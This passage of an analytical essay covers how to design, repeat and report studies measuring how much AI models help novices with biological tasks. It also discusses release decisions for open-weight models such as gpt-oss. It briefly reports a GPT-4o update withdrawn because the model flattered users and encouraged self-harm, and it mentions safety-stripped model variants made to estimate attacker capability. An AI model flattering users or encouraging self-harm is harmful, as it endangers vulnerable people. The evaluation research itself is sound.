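Having AI agents play the novices may not avoid this problem, because agents may behave systematically differently from people. Paskov and colleagues therefore regard them as an aid to designing a study, not as a source of its results. One of the experts they interviewed suggested using agents in pilot studies, where they could quickly reveal a badly worded task or an unintended shortcut. The limitation is even clearer for laboratory work, because a chatbot can't make the physical mistakes a person might, such as dropping a dish of cells.

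When the task is ordinary work, a team can sometimes get results from human users cheaply. Companies often give some users a new AI tool before others, and researchers can compare the two groups if the order of access had nothing to do with ability or motivation. Nobody can study biological attacks this way, but such comparisons could help show how quickly people learn to use new models.

A small group of participants can reveal a large change. If a team added 30 novices with current models to the 2025 laboratory trial, using the same tasks and laboratory, at least six would have to finish the central steps for the difference from the original model group, where four of 77 finished, to be statistically significant. The team would have about a 92% chance of seeing six or more successes if current models had raised the true success rate to 30%, but only a 7% chance if they had doubled it to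 about 10%. Fewer than six successes would therefore rule out a dramatic improvement and little else. Even a clear increase might partly reflect better videos or more practice with AI, unless the team also repeated the original comparison.

Only a complete repeat measures people with and without AI under current conditions. As one researcher told Paskov and colleagues in an interview, a team can't simply rerun an uplift study like a static benchmark, because it has to recruit new people each time. The laboratory trial used roughly 22,600 hours of paid participant time, based on average attendance. Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy needs continuous testing of how people use AI in physical settings. Because full trials are so expensive, this testing will have to rely mostly on the cheaper methods, with an occasional full trial to check that they still get the direction of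 the effect right.

### When a new result could change the decision

Repeating a study is generally worth the cost only if the new result could plausibly cross the threshold that would change a decision.

In a hypothetical example, a developer ran a study a year ago with 150 people in each group. The success rates were 40% with the developer's model, 12% with the best open-weight model at the time, and 5% with pre-AI resources. Marginal uplift was therefore 28 percentage points and total uplift was 35, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. A new open-weight model now does nearly as well as the developer's model on the study's questions.

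The developer's policy requires strict access controls for any model with a marginal uplift of at least 10 points. If people can use the new open-weight model as effectively as the developer's, they will succeed 40% of the time and the marginal uplift will be zero. If many people struggle to run it or follow its advice, the overall success rate might be only 20%, which would leave a marginal uplift of 20 points. The threshold is in the middle of this range, so a new measurement could change the decision.

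A government uses the same study to decide whether to keep paying for extra screening of DNA orders, which it will do as long as AI provides a total uplift of at least 15 points. The new open-weight model doesn't change what people achieved with the developer's model, or what they could do before AI. Newer models may have increased the total, but they are very unlikely to have brought it below 15. The government therefore doesn't need a new trial, even though the study is a year old and its marginal figure is out of date.

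The developer still has to check whether a new measurement would settle its question. Suppose the developer tests the new open-weight model with one group of 150 people, and 24% succeed. The marginal uplift is now 16 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the true value could be on either side of the 10-point threshold. Recruiting thousands more people for the new group would only reduce the margin to about 8, because the old group of 150 contributes that much by itself. To be confident that a measured uplift of 16 points meant a true uplift above 10, the developer would need to test both models again with about 450 people each.

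This calculation takes a few minutes and should come before any recruitment. If the developer can't afford a study of that size, it could keep the access controls in place, since its best estimate is above the threshold. It shouldn't run a small study and treat an inconclusive result as permission to remove the controls.

The rule also depends on a plausible range of values, and expert opinion alone is a poor source for one. The forecasts made before the laboratory trial were far too high, and Hong and colleagues note that forecasters in the social sciences tend to overestimate such effects. A range based on model tests and on where people failed in the earlier study should be more reliable, though it will often be wide.

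Some decisions no longer depend on the uplift figure. Anthropic's ASL-3 floor already covers models that can significantly help novices make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, so a new trial that found more uplift among novices wouldn't by itself require stronger protections under that part of the policy. The same trial could determine whether a company publishes a model's weights, if it finished before the release. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release when a model crosses one of their red lines, but a developer that discovers this after publishing the weights can rely only on measures outside the model.

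A threshold can also move when a company rewrites its safety rules, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026, and an unchanged uplift figure may then fall on the other side of it. The team should compare its existing figure with the new threshold before it considers collecting more data.

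## Repeating a study so that the results can be compared

Suppose a team has decided that a new trial is worth the money. Its 2025 study found an uplift of 15 percentage points, and its 2027 study finds 21. It is tempting to subtract and report that AI now adds 6 points more than it used to. But each uplift is itself a difference between two groups, so the change depends on four scores:

change in uplift = (change in the score with AI) − (change in the score without AI)

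A better model raises only the score with AI. Over two years, other changes can move either score:

| What changed | Score without AI | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | No effect | Usually rises |
| Search results and tutorials | Rises if they improve | Rises, perhaps by less |
| People's skill with AI | No effect if everyone follows the rules | Rises |
| The participants, tasks or grading | Either direction | Either direction, possibly by a different amount |
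| Secret AI use in the comparison group | Rises | No effect |

Two uplift figures on their own can't separate these causes.

### What researchers say about comparison over time

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The studies the experts discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. One expert thought comparing results over time was very difficult even if a team brings back the same people after six months, because they will have become more familiar with AI. Returning participants will also remember the tasks, so it is usually better to recruit new people in the same way as before. Recruiting again is expensive, and Paskov and colleagues conclude that directly comparing successive model versions is often infeasible. But ten of the 16 experts had worked on only one uplift study,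 so they can't have tried to compare two of their own.

Several experts also worried about developers changing a model without announcing it. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing product over several weeks. If some participants get the update earlier than others, that comparison suffers too. Either way, a team that repeats the study later won't know exactly which model the first result applies to.

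Participants' expectations can change too. They can see whether they have a chatbot, so researchers can't hide the assignment as they could with a placebo pill. In 2027, people may give up sooner without AI because they have come to expect its help, which would increase the measured uplift even if the model were no better.

A repeated study can also produce a different result when nothing has changed. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, only about half of published claims in the social and behavioral sciences show the same pattern when researchers test them with new data. A team should therefore consider chance and mistakes before attributing a different result to progress in AI.

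### Building the repeat

The following design deals with many of these problems:

1. Repeat the internet-only group from the first study, with the same instructions, time limit, pay and blocked tools. This group is the anchor arm, meaning a group that repeats a condition from an earlier study so that the two can be compared.
2. Add a group with the best open-weight model. Its score is the moving reference, so the same trial also gives the marginal uplift.
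3. Add a group with the new frontier model.
4. Give every group a core of unchanged tasks from the first study, followed by some harder ones.

The team should recruit all participants from one pool, assign them to groups at random and run the groups during the same weeks. If it ran the internet-only group in spring and the frontier group in autumn, any difference in results could come from differences between the spring and autumn recruits.

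The core tasks make the two studies comparable, so they need the same wording and grading. Graders can become stricter or more lenient over two years without noticing. To check for this, the team can mix some of the 2025 answers in with the new ones and see whether the old answers get the same marks as before.

A repeat study also needs harder tasks, because newer models may all do well on the old ones, as has happened with some biology benchmarks. Participants should do the old core tasks first, so that practice or fatigue from the new tasks can't affect their core scores. The team should report results on the new tasks separately, because there are no earlier results to compare them with, and can add those tasks to the core set in the next repeat.

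The core tasks also have to stay secret. If someone publishes them, a newer model may have learned the answers during training, and people with only a search engine may find them too. A model that does much better on old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty may have been trained on the old ones.

### When the internet-only group improves

In this invented example, a team has 150 people in each group, and the scores are for the core tasks:

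| Group | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only (anchor arm) | 5% | 9% |
| Best open-weight model | Not tested | 22% |
| Newest frontier model | 20% | 30% |
| Uplift of the frontier model over internet only | 15 points | 21 points |

If the team had left out the anchor arm to save money, it would have subtracted the old 5% from the new 30% and reported an uplift of 25 points. The anchor arm shows that people without AI also improved, from 5% to 9%, so the uplift is 21 points. How to interpret that uplift depends on why people without AI improved.

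Search results and video tutorials may have improved. If so, the uplift is 21 points over the internet of 2027 and 25 points over the internet of 2025.

The 2027 participants may instead have been more able, perhaps because more of them had taken a laboratory course. In that case the 30% is too high as well, and the size of the correction depends on how ability affects scores. If greater ability adds 4 points to every group, people like the 2025 participants would have scored 26% with the new model. If it raises the odds of success by the same factor in every group, they would have scored about 19%, slightly less than people scored with the old model. The team can narrow down the possibilities by asking both sets of participants the same questions about their background.

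A third explanation is cheating. If 16% of the internet-only group had secretly used the frontier model and done as well as the people who were allowed to use it, that alone would have raised the group's score from 5% to 9%. The true uplift would then be 25 points.

Readers again need all the success rates, because the uplift rose from 15 to 21 percentage points while the odds ratio fell from about 4.8 to 4.3.

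The improvement might also be due to chance. With 150 people per group, the margin of error is about 6 points for the 4-point rise in the internet-only anchor arm and about 11 points for the 6-point rise in uplift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point rise, the team would have needed about 640 people in the internet-only arm in both years. Recruiting more people in 2027 can only partly make up for a small first study, because the 2025 groups alone leave a margin of about 7 points on the change in uplift, however many people are added later. A team that expects to repeat its study should therefore make the first one larger than it would otherwise need to be.

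### Archived open-weight models

An internet-only group can't show whether people have become better at using AI. To find that out, the team needs to give new participants the same model that earlier participants used, which is often impossible with a closed model.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how hosted models change under the same name. OpenAI's GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default version could change with each release. When researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognize prime numbers, scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. The company may also change hidden instructions, content filters or the search tool, and outsiders can't tell which of these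 caused a change in the answers.

An open-weight model doesn't have this problem if the team keeps its own copy, because the weights in that copy won't change. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded the model, to store a copy if they can, and to report the software and hardware they used. The setup matters because the same model can give different answers on a different one, for example after someone compresses the model to run on cheaper chips.

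For an uplift study, the archive should also include the chat interface, the system prompt and the model's generation settings. Web search is harder to preserve because the live internet changes every day. The team could turn search off for this group or store a fixed collection of pages for the model to search, but either choice makes the condition less like ordinary use.

In the example, the team archives the open-weight model that 22% of participants succeeded with in 2027. In 2029, the team gives the same model to new participants and 27% succeed, while the internet-only group stays at 9%. If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the most likely explanation is that people have learned to use AI better, because the model and the tasks are the same and people without AI have not improved.

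Such skill appears to change quickly. In the programming trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 93% of the developers had already used tools such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor, the code editor with built-in AI that most of them used in the trial. A year later, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers who averaged seven months of experience with agentic coding tools, which carry out programming tasks largely on their own. The two groups differ, so these figures don't measure how much anyone improved, but a comparison between the two years would involve users with different habits.

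Researchers can reduce such differences by training all participants or by balancing the groups by experience, as some experts suggested to Paskov and colleagues. Training makes studies easier to compare, but the results describe trained people and may overstate what an ordinary novice would do. Recording each participant's experience with AI avoids this problem and lets a later team compare people with similar experience.

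Repeating a study with an archived model can also give misleading results, because people who are used to newer models may ask the old one for things it can't do, or trust answers that its first users would have checked. Their scores could then fall even though their general skill with AI has improved. A short practice session with the old model before the test would help.

### Chaining and chain drift

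A team can use an archived model to link studies that share no internet-only group. In the example, the open-weight model added 13 points to internet search in the 2027 study (22% against 9%). In 2029, the newest frontier model gives 40% and the archived open-weight model gives 27%, a difference of another 13 points. The chained estimate of the frontier model's uplift over internet search is therefore 13 + 13, or 26 points.

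The 2029 study in the example also had an internet-only group, which scored 9%. The direct estimate is 40 minus 9, or 31 points. The chained estimate was 5 points too low because it was based on the archived model still adding 13 points to internet search, as it had in 2027. By 2029 the model added 18, since people had become better at using it.

Price statisticians call a similar problem chain drift. They often build a long price series by comparing each month with the one before and multiplying the results. This chained figure can differ from a direct comparison of the first and last months, and the difference is chain drift. Suppose coffee and tea each cost $1 at a shop. In the second month, coffee doubles to $2 and tea halves to 50 cents, so the average of the two price ratios is 1.25. In the third month, both return to $1, and the average ratio is again 1.25. The chained index has risen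 by 56%, although both prices are back where they started.

Uplift measured in points is calculated differently, but small errors in the same direction add up in a similar way. If people's skill kept improving at the pace in the example, the chain would miss 5 points at every link, and after five links the estimate would be 25 points too low. Other practices make the estimate too high. If a team tests several open-weight models and keeps the highest scorer as its next comparator, luck probably raised that model's score a little. The score is too high in the study that selected the model but, on average, not in the next one, so the chain counts the excess as uplift. Replacing the old tasks with ones chosen because earlier models failed them can also inflate each new link.

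Random errors also grow as links are added, but more slowly than drift. With 150 people in each group, the direct estimate of 31 points has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the chained estimate of 26 has a margin of about 13. If each link has a margin of 10 points, a chain of four links has a margin of about 20. Larger groups reduce random error but not drift.

The best remedy is to repeat the original comparison occasionally, even if it is too expensive to include in every study. For example, a team could run an internet-only group in every third study. If the direct result differs from the chained one by more than chance would explain, the team can report the gap and start a new chain from the direct result. Anyone who publishes a chained figure should say how many links it contains, because a reader can't tell from the figure itself.

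### METR's developer trials

METR has tried to repeat an uplift trial, and had trouble with the group working without AI. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They chose the tasks themselves, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. AI made the tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

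METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI now reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

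The measured effect of AI on the returning developers improved by 37 percentage points between the two studies, a change that is fairly unlikely to be due to chance alone. But METR considers the new data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because more developers refused to take part in a study that would make them do some of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If a study loses the tasks on which AI saves the most time, it will underestimate the effect.

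METR (2026) explains that these problems probably make its estimate a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

The second trial differed from the first in other ways too. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the cut contributed to the refusals, but that rising expectations of AI were the main cause. The new developers also came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. If METR had kept the pay and the type of project the same, it would now be easier to tell how much of the change came from AI.

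An outside reanalysis, TFD's (2026) *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives a rough idea of how much the missing tasks could matter. It found a 6% reduction in time across the whole published sample and a 12% reduction on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI was unusually helpful for these, and arrived at a reduction of about 20%. This last figure is a deliberately high illustration, as TFD acknowledges, because the published data don't include tasks nobody submitted.

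Some developers had also been selective about which tasks they included in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. A bias that stayed the same would partly cancel out when METR compared the two trials, but this one probably changed because developers became more reluctant to work without AI.

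METR's trials also lacked a true anchor arm, even though both included tasks done without AI. The developers brought their own tasks, so nobody can tell whether people without AI had become faster or slower since 2025. The meaning of "without AI" also changes over time. Developers in the first trial could still use search engines, some of which already used AI in the background, and the same rule in a later trial would give the comparison group more AI help.

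METR has since tried a design in which no one works without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

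That figure compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one helps relative to no AI. It also can't be compared directly with the 18% from the earlier trial, which is a reduction in time and corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Both models are closed, so a later team can reuse them only while Anthropic keeps them available. If METR added a group with an archived open-weight model, later studies could link their results to these by testing that model again, for as long as someone kept a working copy.

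### How long to keep an AI-free group

Studies of everyday programming already struggle to recruit an AI-free group, and METR expects the problem to get worse. In its survey, the typical participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, but it suggests that modest pay won't persuade everyone to go without. METR also notes that trials may become more expensive as working without AI takes more extra effort.

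Studies of dangerous biology probably have less of this problem. The researchers choose the tasks, so participants can't hold back the ones where AI would help most, and novices have no habit of using AI for laboratory work to give up. But people who rely on chatbots for other things may still refuse to join, or quit if assigned to the internet-only group. A team can watch for this by requiring everyone to agree to either assignment before being assigned to a group, and by recording how many people decline and how many later drop out of each group.

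People in the comparison group may also stay in the study but secretly use AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that someone who doesn't get the drug in a medical trial usually can't obtain it, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Suppose the true uplift is 20 points in two successive studies. If 10% of the comparison group secretly use AI in the first study and 30% in the second, and they benefit as much as the AI group, the measured uplift falls from 18 points to 14. The model would seem to have become less helpful, even though only the amount of cheating changed.

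The experts suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two groups. They also proposed an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. The amnesty is especially useful when a study is repeated because it gives the team an estimate of cheating in each year. Some teams remove participants who broke the rules, but this can introduce a new bias if those people were unusually determined or unusually stuck. Publishing the result with and without them is safer. Prizes for success also need care because they make participants behave more like motivated attackers but give the comparison group a reason to cheat.

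A team that can still run a group without AI should therefore compare it now with a group using an open-weight model that the team can archive. Later studies can use the archived model as their baseline, but their results can be related back to internet search only if one study has tested both. Once nobody is willing to work without AI, the team can no longer make that comparison.

After that, any new estimate of total uplift will depend on the chain and become less certain with each link. Measuring marginal uplift doesn't require an AI-free group, because the team can test the frontier model and the best open-weight model in the same study.

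## Reporting the result and using it in release decisions

Someone who audits an old uplift study spends much of the time reconstructing things the original team knew on the day it finished. The team can save later readers that work by writing down six things:

1. the tested model, with its exact version, settings and active safeguards
2. the first and last day of data collection, since publication may come months later
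3. everything the comparison group could use and everything the team blocked
4. how many people took part in each group and how many succeeded
5. the best open-weight model available on the last day, how the team identified it and, if possible, how well people did with it
6. the event that would end the marginal claim, described precisely enough for a stranger to check

Reporting the success rates, rather than only a ratio, lets a later reader recalculate the uplift against any reference. The open-weight alternative is the hardest item to recover afterward, because index scores get revised and hosted versions of old models disappear.

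### What two existing standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. The paper considers a report not detailed enough for independent scrutiny unless it earns full marks on all 28. The standard grades only the reporting, so a weak test that a developer describes fully can still score well.

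STREAM covers benchmarks, which models take alone, and has only preliminary advice on human uplift studies, but several of its criteria also suit those studies. Developers have to specify which version of the model they tested and whether it is the one they released. If human experts took the same test, developers have to report the time and resources the experts had. Developers also have to describe what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and forecast how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it. For a model whose weights the developer will publish, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months.

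McCaslin and colleagues also recognize the problem with moving references. They let a developer without human results compare its model with another model, but warn that these comparisons can "ratchet" as the reference models become more capable. But none of the 28 criteria requires developers to name the best open-weight alternative. The forecast concerns the developer's own models, so a report could get full marks without mentioning anyone else's.

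*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, is closer to what an uplift study needs because its 33 guidelines are for trials with human participants. It includes a template sentence for stating a result, and a finding that doesn't fit the template is usually overstated. The template covers the participants and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the study period, and ends with a caveat that any wider claim needs more evidence.

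The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05. A team would need about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting an effect. Detecting the 8-point marginal uplift in the earlier worked example would then take about 550 people per group instead of 325.

| What to report | STREAM | 2026 trial guidelines |
|---|---|---|
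| Model, version and safeguards | Required | Model, version, settings and prompts |
| Dates of data collection | No separate criterion | Study period |
| Control resources | Time and resources of any human comparison group | Control condition, with reasons for choosing it |
| Success rates for every group | Scores with uncertainty | Effect in original units, plus figures for each group |
| Best open-weight alternative | Not required | Not required |
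| Expiry of the marginal claim | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion, but no later event | Limits on where the result applies, but no later event |

A team can follow either standard and add the two missing items in a few sentences.

### A model statement

The following statement reports the hypothetical 2027 study from the previous section, which had 150 people in each group:

> Between March 1 and April 23, 2027, the team randomly assigned 450 novices to three groups of 150. With Model A (version of February 12, safety filters off), 45 people (30%) completed the core tasks. With Model B, an open-weight model, 33 people (22%) did. With internet search but all AI tools blocked, 14 people (9%) did. Model B had the highest score of any open-weight model on the team's private test questions on both March 1 and April 23. Model A's total uplift over internet search without AI was 21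 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 30). Its marginal uplift over Model B was 8 points (−2 to 18), so Model A may add nothing for people who can use Model B. Once a newer open-weight model clearly beats Model B on the private questions, the 8-point figure is probably too high. Once one equals Model A on them, the claim of marginal uplift no longer holds. The UK AI Security Institute holds a copy of the questions and of Model A's answers.

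The statement gives two conditions because marginal uplift starts to shrink well before it reaches zero. An outside body holds the questions because otherwise only the team could check whether either condition had been met, and a developer might have reasons not to check. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for details too dangerous to publish, in which the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

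The interval for marginal uplift includes zero, but the statement leaves out the phrase "no significant marginal uplift" because readers could easily mistake it for evidence of no uplift. To support a claim of little or no effect, the trial guidelines suggest equivalence testing instead. The team decides in advance how large a difference would still be negligible, say 5 points, and makes the claim only if the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Here the interval extends to 18 points, so it fails this test. If the true success rate were 25% with both models, a team would need roughly 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. Hardly anyone will run a laboratory trial that large, so claims that a model adds no uplift will usually rest on tests of the models themselves.

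### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

The best-documented release decision based on a moving reference is OpenAI's publication of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Because attackers can modify an open-weight model, the OpenAI team made its own modified versions to estimate the most the model could do in biology and cybersecurity. The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

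In biology, the team compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading o3's safeguards.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
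| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Average of four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

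The open-weight baseline changed while OpenAI was measuring it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after the SecureBio analysis was complete, so that comparison included only DeepSeek's model.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. The results broadly support this, but the clearest lead over the open-weight models came on the test that most resembled laboratory work. For that test, PhD scientists wrote up procedures they had used but that nobody could find online, then added mistakes for the models to diagnose. An average across all the tests would partly hide this lead.

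The comparison was also uneven because OpenAI did not modify the other open-weight models or give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. The underestimate probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

In cybersecurity, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3. None of the gpt-oss versions did better than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results suggest that gpt-oss had limited hacking ability, but they don't measure its marginal uplift over other open-weight models, because the team didn't test any.

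Human experts answered some of the biology questions as a baseline, but nobody did the tasks with a model's help, so the tests compared what the models could do, not how much each would help a novice. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the release decision, along with how attacks might happen and which safeguards were available. They relied more on the comparison with existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once the weights are public.

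### The same scores under different rules

OpenAI's conclusion depended on which reference it chose. Applied to the biology results, five plausible rules would have led to different decisions:

| Release the model only if it... | Result for modified gpt-oss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| is no more capable overall than o3 | Equal or lower, except for 1 point on one test | Release |
| stays below OpenAI's "High" threshold | Below o3 overall, which OpenAI had judged to be under the threshold | Release |
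| does not substantially exceed existing open-weight models | Mostly small leads | Release, depending on the meaning of "substantially" |
| does not exceed existing open-weight models at all | Ahead on at least one test | Withhold |
| adds less than a set amount to what novices can do with search alone | Not measured | Unknown |

The fourth row applies the European transport principle described earlier. OpenAI's reasoning combined the second and third.

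A developer that sees the scores before setting its decision rule can pick a rule that allows the release it wants. McCaslin and colleagues therefore give full credit only if a developer says whether it registered its interpretation, publicly or with a credible outside party, before testing. For a release decision, that registration should include the reference used for comparison and the size of the difference that counts as substantial.

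### The moving-target criticism

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, object that OpenAI's approach is based on a "moving target", depends on the company's internal rules and had no external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, so the public can only take those companies' word that the models were safe.

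The complaint about the moving target applies the boiling frog argument to a real release. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the model's small lead over existing open-weight models became part of the baseline for the next developer.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the article, but its supporters could give two replies. They could say that withholding the weights would have prevented only the harm that gpt-oss added to what other free models already made possible, which is what a moving reference measures. They could also say that OpenAI used a fixed reference as well, since its "High" threshold for biology measured help to a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, whatever other companies released later. Wallace and colleagues had themselves cautioned that open-weight developers also need to consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level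 through small increases in risk.

I find the second reply fairly convincing for this release but much less so as a general defense. OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that o3 was below it and can rewrite it. SecureBio helped run some of the tests but could not stop the release. The criticism about oversight therefore still holds, even if the one about the moving target doesn't. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had also treated a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. An open-weight model at that level would have failed the fixed test, and OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to release it anyway because its marginal uplift was small.

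Özcan and colleagues also report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safety training have appeared since the release. This supports OpenAI's decision to test modified versions, because attackers have no reason to use the original.

### Safeguards that buy time

A developer can't reverse a decision to publish a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can keep its safeguards for now, reconsider them next month, and undo a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

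In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that attempts to keep a dangerous capability from ever spreading will fail, because reaching any given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper. But there is a delay between the first frontier model with the capability and the time when almost anyone can get it. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare, for example by improving screening of DNA orders or fixing vulnerable software.

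The time to match is a rough upper limit on how long the buffer lasts. If a closed model's safeguards work, most attackers have to wait until an open-weight model matches its capabilities. Open-weight models took about eight and a half months to match GPT-5 on Epoch's general index.

Safeguards can still be valuable after marginal uplift starts to fall. Suppose attackers would succeed 30% of the time with a closed model and 22% of the time with the best open-weight model, which catches up steadily over ten months. If attackers make 100 attempts a month, the closed model's safeguards would prevent about 40 successful attacks over those ten months, provided they hold. If the developer's rules let it remove the safeguards once marginal uplift falls below 5 percentage points, it could do so in less than four months, when about 16 of the 40 preventable attacks are still to come.

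The calculation also leaves out what defenders do in the meantime. If DNA suppliers need eight months to install better screening, keeping the safeguards that long could allow them to finish before most attackers have the capability. Dropping the safeguards in the fourth month would leave more than four months without either protection. The right date for relaxing safeguards therefore depends partly on defenders' progress, which no uplift study measures.

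Three things can make the buffer shorter than it looks. Skilled attackers may get past the safeguards and have the capability on the day of release. The interval may also be too short to put a defense in place. AISI's comparison put the open-weight GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, and an organization that needs a year to replace its old software would not finish in that time. Finally, defenders may not learn about the buffer in time to use it. If the 2025 laboratory trial had found a large uplift, the paper would have been published too late to warn them. A team that finds a large uplift should tell the people responsible for defenses at once and write the paper afterward.

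Open-weight developers can create a shorter buffer of their own by releasing in stages, which gives defenders a head start until the weights are public. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote that account, so an outside check would be useful.

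### When a rival releases a comparable model

Some company policies let a developer end the buffer early. The 2025 rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described earlier, all allowed this in some form when another developer's comparable model had weaker protection.

The effect of these clauses depends heavily on what counts as a comparable model. On Epoch's general index, open-weight models caught up with GPT-5 in either January or April 2026, depending on the statistical rule. A company that used the January date would drop its safeguards nearly three months sooner, based on an index that provides little information about biology.

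Attackers may not have switched to a comparable model just because one has been released, and a rival's closed model may be withdrawn or gain better safeguards a month later. Before relaxing any safeguards, a company should have evidence that the alternative works for the attackers it is worried about and that it will stay available, as an open-weight model will.

Developers of open-weight models must also decide how much testing to do. Tse and colleagues would base this on how the model compares with closed models. A model that exceeds the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it would need only simplified tests. An open-weight model that brings novices to 22% would get the strictest treatment if the best closed model brings them to 20%, but much lighter treatment if it brings them to 40%. The open-weight model's total uplift is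 the same in both cases, and if the closed model has strong safeguards, the open-weight model may be the most useful one an attacker can get.

Their framework limits this problem by suspending any release that crosses an absolute "red line". It also treats society's defenses as part of the threshold, so the same model could be too dangerous to release now but acceptable once defenses improve. This is consistent with Toner's argument, provided someone checks whether the defenses have improved.

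### Who supplies the moving reference

A marginal uplift figure requires current information about the best open-weight model. Developers of open-weight models are the obvious source, but few provide what is needed. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026, and proposed four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights. Developers had followed all four practices for one family and none of them for most families.

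A team that wants to know how much an open-weight model could help a novice in a laboratory after someone has removed its safety training probably won't find the answer in the developer's report. Many developers publish scores for programming and mathematics. The other 36 families may not be dangerous, and their developers may have run other tests.

Government institutes fill part of the gap. The AISI and CAISI tests discussed earlier covered models from three developers (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot) and focused on cybersecurity. For biology, a team will usually have to test several open-weight models itself and should budget for this from the start.

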